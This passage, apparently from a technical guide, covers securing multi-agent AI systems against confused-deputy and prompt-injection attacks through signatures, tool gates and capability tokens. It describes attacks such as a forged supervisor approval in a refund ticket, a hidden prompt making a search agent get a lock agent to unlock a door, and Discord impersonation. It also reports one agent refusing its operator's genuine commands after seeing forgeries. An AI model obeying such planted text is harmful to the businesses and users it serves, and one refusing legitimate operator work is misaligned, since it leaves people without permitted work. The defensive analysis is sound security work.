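| Replayed command | stop clients that may not publish to the topic | the receiver rejects the repeated nonce |
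| Direct message to a safety topic | stop clients that may not publish to the topic | stop it only if the receiver also checks which signers may give the command |

Together, these measures would have stopped all four messages from a client without permissions or keys of its own. But an agent that is allowed to unlock the door could still follow an instruction in a calendar entry to do so, because its command would arrive on the right topic with a valid signature and a new nonce.

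The tests also had an unexpected effect. After a series of forged messages, the coordinating agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, began to treat everything on MQTT as potentially hostile. It refused genuine commands from its operator, who had to reassure it through Telegram, a separate chat service. An attacker could therefore disable such an agent by sending it obvious forgeries, even if it obeyed none of them. A conventional program would not have concluded from the content of its messages that the channel was potentially hostile.

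Zhan and colleagues report that this happened once, so their report doesn't show how often agents would react this way. Signing could help if the software around the model dropped every message with a bad signature before the model saw it. If the software only attached a warning, the model would still read the forgeries and might again decide that the channel was compromised.

### What the model learns about the sender

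A verified identity is useful only if it reaches whatever makes the decision. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced how OpenClaw, the open-source software that runs the agents in that home, and three related systems prepare text for the model. None gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the user may do. One system, IronClaw, keeps an identifier internally but drops it just before the text reaches the model. Another adds the sender's first name, which is neither verified nor unique. OpenClaw's developers designed it for a single trusted operator, so the omission matters less in that setting than in a shop that reads complaints from strangers.

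The researchers then tested whether models would use the missing information. They wrote 135 pairs of office tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. In a typical pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified employee in one version and an unverified outsider in the other, and the agent should comply only with the employee. Without a label naming the author, the two versions look identical to the model, and ten models handled both correctly in 6.2% of pairs. When the software supplied a label, the share rose to 49.6%. The models refused 91% of the outsiders' requests but carried out 58% of the employees'.

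In other pairs, a verified colleague asked for something that the user's session might or might not permit. The label had no significant effect, because the colleague's identity was the same in both versions. Adding a list of permitted actions raised the score from 6.2% to 50.2%. So models need separate evidence for identity and for authority, and even with both they made many mistakes in both directions. The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

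An attacker can also write a false label into the message itself. When Siu and colleagues put false author labels or permissions into documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed one, while DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false permissions. The software could strip incoming text of anything that resembles one of its own labels.

An agent may also identify people differently in different channels. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the owner normally wrote, the agent checked the user's fixed ID number and noticed the deception. In a new channel, it accepted the display name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. Code that checked the ID number on every message would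 have applied the same check in both channels.

### Delivering, authorising and acting

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with three diagrams. A communication graph shows who can deliver messages to whom. An authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of people or programs whose joint signatures are enough to authorise it. (A hypergraph is a graph in which a line can join any number of points.) An execution graph shows who can ask a tool to perform the action, and whether the tool checks the signatures first.

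The same agent may appear in different positions in the three diagrams. In the researchers' example, an employee claims $100 in expenses that nobody has approved. A relay can deliver a signed statement that the claim is approved, even if the relay has no right to sign one. The agent that receives the statement may be able to request the payment without having the right to approve it.

For a tool that checks signatures, the statement and its signatures form a proof. Let S be the set of different signers in the proof, and 𝒬 the collection of groups that may authorise the action. The proof is valid if

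- the signatures apply to this claim, this action and this object,
- the proof has not expired, and
- some group Q in 𝒬 is contained in S.

Zhu and colleagues then ask how many signers an attacker must control to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. They call the answer the authority cut, written κ:

κ = min { |Q| : Q in 𝒬 },

which is the size of the smallest group that can authorise the action. If one manager can approve expenses alone, 𝒬 = {{A}} and κ = 1. If any two of three managers must sign, 𝒬 = {{A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}} and κ = 2. Suppose the company then lets the finance director, D, approve urgent claims alone. This adds the group {D}, so κ falls back to 1, although most claims still carry two signatures.

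The calculation assumes that nobody can forge or share a key and that honest signers do not sign false claims without support. If one computer stores two managers' keys, a single break-in gives the attacker both. In this scheme, the triage agent also counts as compromised once it signs the false approval, even though nobody stole its key. If the shop required signatures from two agents that run the same model and read the same ticket, κ would be 2, but one lie might well fool both. A signature from a supervisor would add more protection than one from a second agent.

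The experiments used invented tasks in which an agent could request a protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had one version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. The agent saw the same text in both versions, and the researchers measured how far it relied on what it was told.

The researchers first varied the route a claim took to the agent while keeping its final wording the same. Across four models and 12,480 model calls, none of 27 comparisons met their threshold, a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This does not prove that routes never matter, and a large difference would have been surprising because the text did not tell the agent which route the message had taken. When the relays could rewrite the message, ten of the 27 comparisons met the threshold, but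 no effect appeared in more than two models. In one setting, switching between two routes reduced wrongful actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 5 but increased them by 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. For the shop, this suggests paying attention to how the triage agent rewords a ticket as well as how many agents the ticket passes through.

In another experiment, a signed message showed that its sender was genuine and had been given authority to approve. When a claim was false, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often if the claim was signed than if it was unsigned, and Nemotron 3 Super did so 33 to 38 points more often. Requests on true claims rose by about as much. The signature therefore made the models more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones, which they could not have done anyway because the text was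 identical. Only these two models passed the study's checks, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a verified identity from that of delegated authority.

A later experiment showed three models a verified identity that carried no authority to approve the action. Claude never requested the action, with or without the identity, and Llama requested it on 98% of false claims in both cases. Adding the identity lowered Nemotron's rate on false claims from 50% to zero, but adding a line of irrelevant metadata in the same format raised it to 83%, so Nemotron may have been reacting to the format rather than the identity. An operator cannot assume that a "verified" label will make a model more or less careful.

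Checking the proof in the tool gave a much clearer result. The researchers tested four models on false claims with invalid proofs, using 240 cases per model. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of cases, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because its code rejects every invalid proof. The absence of completed requests therefore confirms that the check was in place but doesn't measure the models' judgement. After each of the tool's 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true state of the claim, and the model always chose a safe step.

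The same check lets a false claim through if the proof is valid. No false claim led to an action until the number of compromised signers reached the authority cut, at which point every one did. These results come only from Llama, which acts readily, because Claude and Nemotron failed the behavioural tests for inclusion. But the tool would have accepted the same proofs from any model, because it cannot check whether the claim is true.

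Requiring more signatures may also make an agent too cautious. In an earlier experiment under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action on only 0.8% of true claims. A shop using such an agent would almost never pay a justified refund.

### A genuine signature on a false approval

Suppose the shop adopts everything described so far. The triage agent's software signs each request with a key that the model has no access to, adds a nonce, and publishes the request to a topic that no other program may use. When the false refund request arrives, the refund agent's software checks the signature, the nonce and the topic. All three pass because the triage agent did write the message and is allowed to request refunds of this size, even though the supervisor's approval exists only in the customer's ticket.

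*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks made before and after a message is signed. In the system it tests, one agent reads a user's request and lists its requirements, ordinary code signs the list, and other agents use it to reach a decision. Code then checks the decision against the list before carrying it out. When an attacker altered a signed list as it passed between agents, the system never carried out a decision that broke a requirement. When the list was unsigned, the system carried out such a decision in 79% of runs on the main model, Qwen3-8B.

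The researchers then inserted a single hostile line before the signing step. The system signed the corrupted list, and the later checks faithfully enforced it:

| Model | Decisions that broke a requirement, no attack | With one hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

The tests used small open models on artificial tasks, and stronger models would probably make fewer errors when extracting the requirements. Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run on the list before it is signed. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every decision that the hostile line had caused, but they also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. They used word lists taken from the attack texts, so they would probably do worse against new wording.

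A receiver could instead ask for evidence written by something other than the sender. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) begins with almost the same case as the shop's: one agent asks another to refund $120 and adds that a person, Alice, has approved refunds of up to $200. In Ghosh's design, a separate service records approvals and tool calls in a log that agents cannot write to. An agent that claims an approval must attach the matching record and a cryptographic proof that the record is in the log. The receiver's software treats the claim as proven only if the record supports it.

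The record must also show what the person approved. Agents in this system name their own tool calls, so an agent could name a harmless file-reading request "refund-81-approved" and get a person to approve it. The software therefore compares the approval with the request's content and ignores the request's name.

Ghosh tested the design on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It accepted 10 of the lies, while a standard agent protocol without such evidence accepted all of them. In each of the 10, the sender cited a genuine but outdated record of a passing software test. The code had since changed, and the test now failed. A record of a supervisor's approval would be outdated in the same way if the supervisor later withdrew it. The design also depends on the recording service, since anyone who controlled it could create evidence for any claim.

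The shop could build a simpler version with its existing broker. Supervisors would approve refunds in their own program, which would be the only one allowed to publish to `shop/approvals`. Each approval would state an order number and an amount. When a request mentions an approval, ordinary code would look for a current one that matches. For order 1042 it would find none, and the refund agent could treat the sentence about the supervisor as something a customer wrote.

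The ticket also includes a claim that the parcel arrived damaged. The shop has no record of the parcel's condition on arrival, and a signature from the customer would prove only who made the complaint. The shop therefore has to decide how much it is willing to pay on the customer's word.

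## Checking the tool call instead of the message

The shop can write that decision into code that runs just before any money moves. This code is a tool gate, a deterministic check outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. The gate checks only the proposed action, so it does not have to evaluate the ticket or the agent's reasoning.

### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output.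 The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It used its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one applied to a given write. Checking for suspicious file names would not have helped, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The engineers added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

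The compiler's code was correct when written and became unsafe when someone added the permission for the directory. Similarly, an agent that only summarises complaints can become a confused deputy once it gets a payment tool. The engineers could have examined every place where the compiler opened a file, but an agent's code can't be checked that way.

Permission to publish to a topic that an agent acts on therefore gives a publisher indirect access to that agent's tools, even if the tools' access lists don't include the publisher. This is weaker than direct access because the agent may refuse, but nothing in the broker ensures that it will.

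*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one agent uses its right to send messages to get another to unlock a door. The test system, AIOS-AutoGen, broadcasts each agent's messages to all the others, like a topic to which every agent subscribes. A user installs a web search agent from an outside source, and its hidden system prompt tells it to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the unlocking tool, but it broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door", and the lock agent does so. The attack also works if the search agent has no malicious prompt but reads a web page that contains the instruction.

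### How a gate handles one call

Suppose the refund agent proposes "refund, order 1042, $180". A gate processes the call in four steps:

1. **Intercept.** The software around the model sends the call to the gate, not to the payment tool.
2. **Identify.** The gate establishes which agent is calling and for which task. It must not take this from the call's arguments, because the model writes those.
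3. **Compare.** The gate looks up the policy for that agent and compares the tool and the arguments with it.
4. **Allow or refuse.** If the policy allows the call, the gate runs the tool. If not, nothing reaches the tool, and the model receives a refusal. Some gates can also hold a call until a person decides.

*Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses refunds as its example. Its rule permits the refund tool when the amount is below $1,000, so the gate allows a refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000. The gate also refuses any action that no rule permits. To keep the tutorial simple, AWS switches off the login at the gate, so anyone who can reach its address can request a refund. AWS tells readers to use a login in production.

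### What the gate depends on

A gate gives a guarantee only if every call goes through it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this condition complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are tempted to bypass checks. If the refund agent knows the payment service's password, it can make payments without the gate. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a design in which the gate keeps the password and the agent never receives it. The paper adds that removing a tool from the list an agent sees is not enough if the tool still accepts calls.

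An agent that can run terminal commands is harder to gate. According to *Tether* (2026), existing gates rely on calls having known effects and explicit targets, which terminal commands often lack. For example, a command that runs a script may not show what the script will change. *Tether* instead infers the effects from the script's requests to the operating system and the network. *Kairos* (2026) also checks at that level, because a gate at the tools can check only the actions that an agent declares.

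The agent must also be unable to change the policy. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) lets an agent request calls but not edit rules or issue approvals. Some designs have a model write a new policy for each task, but hostile text could influence the policy if that model read it. In *Trident* (2026), the policy-writing model sees the user's request, a fixed base policy and the tool definitions, but not tool results. This protects a person who gives an assistant a task. In the shop, a stranger's ticket starts the task, so a model that wrote its policy from the ticket might well permit a refund of $180. The shop's staff therefore have to write the rules in advance.

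Designers disagree about what a gate should do when it produces no decision. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing by default, because people soon report a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed. Millstone and colleagues' gate refuses calls if it cannot load its policy. Ji and colleagues' gate allows any call that no rule covers. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let a call proceed if the gate crashes, so that a programming error does not block legitimate work. For a tool that pays out money, this would give an attacker a reason to look for inputs that crash the gate.

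### When the reviewing agent is compromised

Safin and colleagues built a pipeline of four components to test whether a gate still works after an attacker has taken over an agent. A supervisor program passes each task to a researcher agent, which gathers information, then to a validator agent, which approves or rejects the action, and then to an executor, which carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The gate is in the executor and requires a signed token valid for only one task. The gate also looks up the proposed action in a separate policy. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds.

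One attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe action without the gate and none with it, although the validator was compromised in every run. The attacker held the secret for signing tokens, so the policy alone blocked the unsafe actions. In a single run of the 60 tasks with the policy as the only check, the executor again carried out no unsafe action.

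The figure of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the policy came from the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe. Safin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, and again the gate let no unsafe action through. But they also wrote this list themselves, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a gate can enforce a correct policy when the agents before it have failed, but not how hard it is to write such a policy for a real company.

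A different attack left the validator in place and planted a false approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. No unsafe action followed, even without the gate. However, the attack led the validator to block many legitimate tasks, 59% without the gate and 49% with it. The gate cannot have caused this difference, which could be due to chance, because it acts only after the validator has approved something.

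A filter that removed claims of prior approval before the validator read them cut the blocked share to 7.4%. Without the suspicious text, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the gate then stopped all of them. The planted approvals were obvious, so this filter might miss the shop's false ticket, which mentions a supervisor only in passing. That would not affect the gate's policy check, which never reads the document.

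### Written rules and a filtered tool list

Operators who do not have a gate usually list the permitted tools in the system prompt. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared such instructions with a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its job, with between 71 and 182 tools on offer. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

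| Model | No rule | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. With no rule in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool.

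These are small models, and the software forced them to choose a tool every time, so they could not decline. Current models would probably follow a written list better. The proxy's zero does not depend on the model, since the model cannot pick a tool that isn't on its list. If the model tries to call a forbidden tool whose name it invented or found in hostile text, a second check refuses the call. The proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a typical request for the tool list. When Uppala let the models choose freely, the proxy refused no permitted calls.

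But the proxy decides only which agent may use which tool. Uppala notes that it does not cover cases where an agent delegates work to another agent with broader permissions. For example, the shop's triage agent has no payment tool on its list, but its messages still cause payments.

### Following a request back to its source

SEAgent, the gate by Ji and colleagues, does take account of earlier agents. Each agent, tool and database gets labels in advance, such as whether an agent comes from a verified source and how sensitive a tool is. During a request, SEAgent records how information passes between them. One rule blocks a call if any chain of messages leads from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. In the smart lock attack, the chain runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent is normally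 allowed to unlock the door.

SEAgent reduced the success rate of the AgentDojo attacks from 39.1% to zero. In a separate test with harmless tasks for a single agent, it blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds. There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies and relied on case studies such as the smart lock. They left the rules off in their speed tests with several agents, so they did not measure how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

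In the shop, every refund request starts with text from an unverified customer and ends at a sensitive tool, so the rule that protects the door would refuse every refund. The rule checks the path a request takes, so it cannot distinguish a false claim from an honest one that took the same path. SEAgent can ask a person instead of refusing, but in the shop it would have to ask about every refund.

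### A false refund within the limit

If the $200 cap is the gate's only rule, the gate allows the false refund of $180.

No rule that checks only the call would help, because the agent would have proposed exactly the same call if a supervisor really had approved the refund. A gate is a function, so if its only input is the call, it returns the same decision in both cases. To refuse this refund and allow an approved one, the gate needs another input that differs between the two cases and that the attacker cannot write. AWS's refund tool takes only an amount, so its gate could not look up the order even if someone added a rule for it.

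Other researchers have studied misuse within granted limits. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats attacker-influenced text as enough justification for an action. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes attacks that keep the intended tool and amount but change the recipient. *AGATE* (2026) tests a refund workflow much like the shop's, in which a text claims that a standing authorisation exists. Its gate refuses the refund if nobody declared the refund tool for the task, but a broad declaration of permitted tools lets the call pass that check.

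Ji and colleagues used the same weakness against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. A homeowner asked an agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID. The agent followed the planned sequence exactly and gave the attacker access.

### Checking the arguments against records

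The shop's records are an input that customers cannot write, apart from fields such as the delivery note. Suppose the shop decides to pay up to $50 on a customer's word and to require a supervisor's approval above that. A gate could enforce this as follows:

```python
def gate(agent, call):
    if agent != "refund-agent" or call.tool != "refund":
        return "refused"
    order = orders.get(call.order)
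    if order is None or order.refunded:
        return "refused"
    if not 0 < call.amount <= min(order.price, 200):
        return "refused"
    if call.amount > 50 and not approvals.match(call.order, call.amount):
        return "refused"
    order.refunded = True
    payments.refund(order.customer, call.amount)
    return "paid"
```

The approvals are the supervisors' own records from `shop/approvals`. With none for order 1042, the gate refuses the $180.

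Most of these lines come from the ten-line refund program, and they restore its limit on payouts. Without a supervisor's approval, no sequence of tickets can make the gate pay more than $50 per order, or $25,000 for 500 orders at $60 each. (As before, this assumes that only one copy runs at a time.) The money goes to the buyer on record, so an attacker has to buy something first. The agent still decides whether to request a refund and how much, but its mistakes can cost no more than the gate allows.

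Reddy and colleagues tested such checks in a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any well-formed call, even if the airline's written policy forbade it. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left the bookings in the wrong state without any error message. Adding four gates that compared each call with the booking database raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with new seeds gave almost the same gain. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. In the task most like the shop's, a customer lied to obtain a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates, but in at most one of 16 without them.

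A rule can also be wrong. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but only two of them broke the policy, whereas all 161 calls blocked by the cancellation gate did. Even when a refusal is correct, the agent may fail to recover from it. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative. Extra gates brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already checked orders themselves. If the shop controls the payment tool's code, it can put the checks there.

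The shop still has no record of whether a parcel arrived damaged, so an attacker can get $50 by lying. In some other fields, more of the rules can be checked against independent evidence. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for agents that maintain machinery, compares proposed values with a calibrated physical model of the machine, so it can reject an implausible value even from a trusted source.

Li and colleagues check where a tool call's arguments came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and the gate accepts a recipient only from that file. With one model, this reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points. Tasks took 1.63 times as long in a measured subset. This check would not stop the false refund, because its order number and amount come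 from the ticket, as they would in a legitimate request.

### Asking a person

A clerk can judge evidence that no rule covers, such as a photograph of a broken vase. But reviewing 200 refunds a day, at two minutes each, would take one clerk more than six and a half hours.

People also stop reading approval requests when most of them are harmless. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the scrutiny approval is supposed to provide. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can exhaust reviewers' capacity by generating plausible requests until the reviewers are overloaded or approve them out of habit. The shop would do better to send a clerk only the refunds above $50 and to show the order record and the customer's own words next to the agent's summary.

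An approval must apply to one exact call. Otherwise an agent could get approval for $60 and then request $180. Shivakumar and colleagues' gate rejects an edited call that cites an old approval, and it accepts each approval only once. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a held call waits where the agent cannot change it and is refused if nobody decides before it expires. Neither gate can check whether the person's decision was correct.

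Holding a call helps when the available facts do not settle whether an action is authorised. *Kairos* points out that a gate that can only allow or refuse will then either block legitimate work or let attacks through. A payment is hard to reverse, so the gate has to hold it before the money leaves the shop. The agent also needs to know that the payment is pending, or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

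### Limits on number and total

The gate can enforce a daily limit without any information about the tickets. If it allows at most $2,000 in payments a day, an attacker who finds a text that always works can take no more than that before staff have a chance to notice.

An attacker can also block honest refunds by using up the limit with ten false refunds of $200. Separate limits for each customer reduce this problem, but they require a login, and an attacker may open many accounts. All copies of the gate must also share one total, because five copies with separate counts could pay out $10,000.

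The gate has to deduct a payment from the limit before making it, as Shivakumar and colleagues' gate does, because a payment service may fail in a way that leaves it unclear whether the money moved. A failed attempt therefore still counts against the limit. In the code above, the order would already be marked as refunded, so a customer whose payment failed would need a clerk's help.

Limits can also interact in ways that are easy to miss, and widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' examples, an agent is allowed to delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and the gate uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A again under the second permission,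 which nobody intended, but it can no longer delete B.

### Whether the broker can be the gate

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data, which makes a streaming broker, put their gate between the agent and its tools. They tested it in 3,621 trials on imitations of the business services Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, the gate reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. Agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the gate (60.9%, down from 79.1%), partly because some of what they had done without it was forbidden. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points. The evaluation did not include human approval or cumulative limits, and the gate does not secure messages between agents.

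Checking permissions only at the broker would miss tool calls that agents make directly, as they do to MCP servers in Solace Agent Mesh. An MQTT broker could stop the triage agent from publishing to a payment topic, but it could not distinguish an $18 refund from a $180 one, because it does not inspect payloads.

The broker can, however, force calls to go through a separate gate:

```
refund agent -> shop/payments/proposed -> gate -> payment service
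```

Only the refund agent may publish to this topic, so the topic identifies the caller. Only the gate may read the topic, and only the gate has the payment service's password. If the broker delivers a proposal twice, the gate rejects the second copy because the order already has a refund. Manditereza describes a similar approval service for oven temperatures.

The payment gate would not stop the refund agent from disclosing a customer's address in a reply. Preventing that would require a second check between the agent and `shop/replies/out`, and a fixed program could not reliably check free text. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that the gate had withheld, because the agent had inferred it from other information.

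## Passing narrowed permissions along a chain of messages

Even with the payment gate in place, the refund agent has standing permission to propose a refund on any order, although it handles one ticket at a time. The shop could instead give the agent no refund permission of its own and attach permission for one refund to each request. This would avoid the problem Hardy found in the compiler, because the agent would have only the requester's authority and could not confuse that authority with its own.

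A capability token can carry such a permission. It is an unforgeable credential that specifies which actions its holder may perform, such as refunding up to $50 on order 1042 before 10:10. The payment tool allows or rejects a refund based on the token, so it does not need its own list of agents and their rights.

### One order, $50, ten minutes

Suppose the payment service issues a token to the program that supervisors use. Each morning, that program gives the triage agent a narrower token, and the triage agent's software attaches an even narrower one to each refund request. Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

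| Holder | Orders | Limit per refund | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' program | all | $200 | until the end of the month |
| Triage agent | all | $50 | until 18:00 today |
| Refund agent | 1042 | $50 | from 10:00 to 10:10 |

Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ be the sets of tool calls that these tokens permit, from the top row down. Attenuation requires

*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁,

so nobody can pass on more than they received. The payment tool can enforce this by accepting a call only if it meets every condition that anyone in the chain has added. At 10:05, a refund of $50 on order 1042 meets them all. A refund of $180 exceeds the limit, a refund on order 1043 is for the wrong order, and any refund at 10:11 is too late. If a hostile ticket persuaded the triage agent to write a limit of $500 into the last token, the tool would still apply the $50 limit from the token before it. *AGENTCAP* (2026),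 a token system for agents, treats any request to widen a permission as malformed.

Anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it. The issuer can make stolen copies useless by binding the token to one holder. To do this, it includes the holder's public key in the token, and the caller must prove to the tool that it has the matching secret key. The issuer can also revoke a token before it expires. *AGENTCAP* checks the whole chain for revocation at each use, so revoking the triage agent's morning token also disables every token derived from it.

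The subset rule limits each call but not the total across calls. The refund agent could use its token twice within the ten minutes and pay $100, unless the tool accepts each token only once. A triage agent with a budget of $1,000 could pass on the full $1,000 to each of two agents, which could then spend $2,000. To avoid this, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) limits each new budget to what remains of the parent's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says the software must check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last item. These totals therefore need a shared record, as the gate's daily limit does.

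Like the payment gate, a token limits how much a lying customer can get but does not reveal the lie.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares several proposals of this kind. All of them record the whole chain, narrow permissions at each hop and tie those permissions to a task. The paper describes this approach as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

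### Macaroons and token exchange

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, showed how a holder can narrow a token without contacting its issuer. Their method uses HMAC, a function that computes a short digest from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the digest without the key or work back from the digest to the key. If the payment service has a secret key K and picks a random number N, the refund agent's token comes about like this:

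```
s0 = HMAC(K,  N)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 200")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 50")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "order = 1042")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time <= 10:10")
```

Each holder uses the current digest as the key for the next one, then leaves the old digest out of the token it passes on. The refund agent receives N, the four conditions and s4. It can add a fifth condition, but removing the time limit would require s3, which it cannot compute from s4. The payment service has K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with s4.

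Only a service that has K can do this check, so the refund agent's software cannot recognise a fake token until it tries to use it. Tokens based on public-key signatures do not have this drawback. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons' only advantages over such systems are that they are faster and easier to adopt.

Many companies already use OAuth, the standard that lets one online service access a user's account on another. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends OAuth with token exchange, a way to pass on permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent sends an authorisation server its own credential and the user's token. The server returns a new token that lists the user and the agent separately, so a tool can check who is acting and for whom.

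Unlike a macaroon, OAuth 2.0 token exchange requires a reachable server at every hop. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that in longer chains, a token can list earlier agents, but the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking that list. Their draft proposes six ways to do so.

### Certificate chains in a shared broker network

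In 2006, Pesonen, Eyers and Bacon applied capability chains to publish-subscribe in *A Capability-Based Access Control Architecture for Multi-Domain Publish/Subscribe Systems*. They designed a broker network for organisations that share infrastructure, such as the more than fifty largely autonomous police forces in Britain.

Each topic or message type has an owner, who signs a certificate for another organisation's access control manager. The manager signs narrower certificates for its own programs. When a program wants to subscribe, it shows the whole chain to its local broker and proves that it has the secret key matching the last certificate. The broker accepts only what every certificate in the chain allows. In one example, the owner grants an organisation access to all of the owner's message types. The organisation's manager then lets one program subscribe to a single type, and only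 to messages in which a certain field is at least 500. The program may then ask for messages in which that field exceeds 800.

The owner's public key is part of the topic's name, so any broker can tell whose signature must come first in the chain. Each request also carries a timestamp and the program's signature, which lets brokers further along the route reject old copies.

Pesonen's later dissertation, *A capability-based access control architecture for multi-domain publish/subscribe systems* (2008), gives the example of a detective with a court order to track one car. The detective's certificate allows a subscription only to sightings of that car's number plate.

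The certificates cover connecting to the network, creating or extending topics, publishing and subscribing, but not what a subscriber does after receiving a message. For the shop, a chain of these certificates could establish that the refund agent may read `shop/refunds/requests`, but the payment tool would need a separate chain to authorize the refund.

Pesonen and colleagues also assumed that parties who know each other would exchange certificates outside the messaging system, whereas the shop's refund tokens would travel inside messages to whichever programs have subscribed.

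### Why tokens and topics fit badly together

If the triage agent publishes a request with a bearer token, every subscriber to that topic receives a working permission to refund order 1042, and the monitoring program's database stores a copy. The triage agent therefore has to bind the token to its recipient, but because of space decoupling, it doesn't know which program that is. The shop could store the refund agent's public key in the triage agent's settings, but it would have to update them whenever it replaced the refund agent or started another copy with a different key.

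Macaroons offer a partial solution, because a condition can require proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues describe an emailed link to a private image that works only for people who can prove they belong to a certain group, even if others see the email. The triage agent could likewise require proof that the caller is one of the shop's "refund handlers", and would need to know only the group's name, not its members. However, the service that confirms membership would have to be running when the refund agent acts. The payment tool would also have to accept each token only once, since every member of the group could use the same one.

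Token expiry conflicts with time decoupling, just as rejecting old messages does. If the refund agent goes down overnight, a ten-minute token will probably expire in the queue. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with tasks that take days or weeks. But if the shop makes its tokens valid for two days, a thief has two days to use a stolen bearer token. Binding the token to a holder stops the thief from using it, but a misled agent can still use a valid token left over from an earlier ticket.

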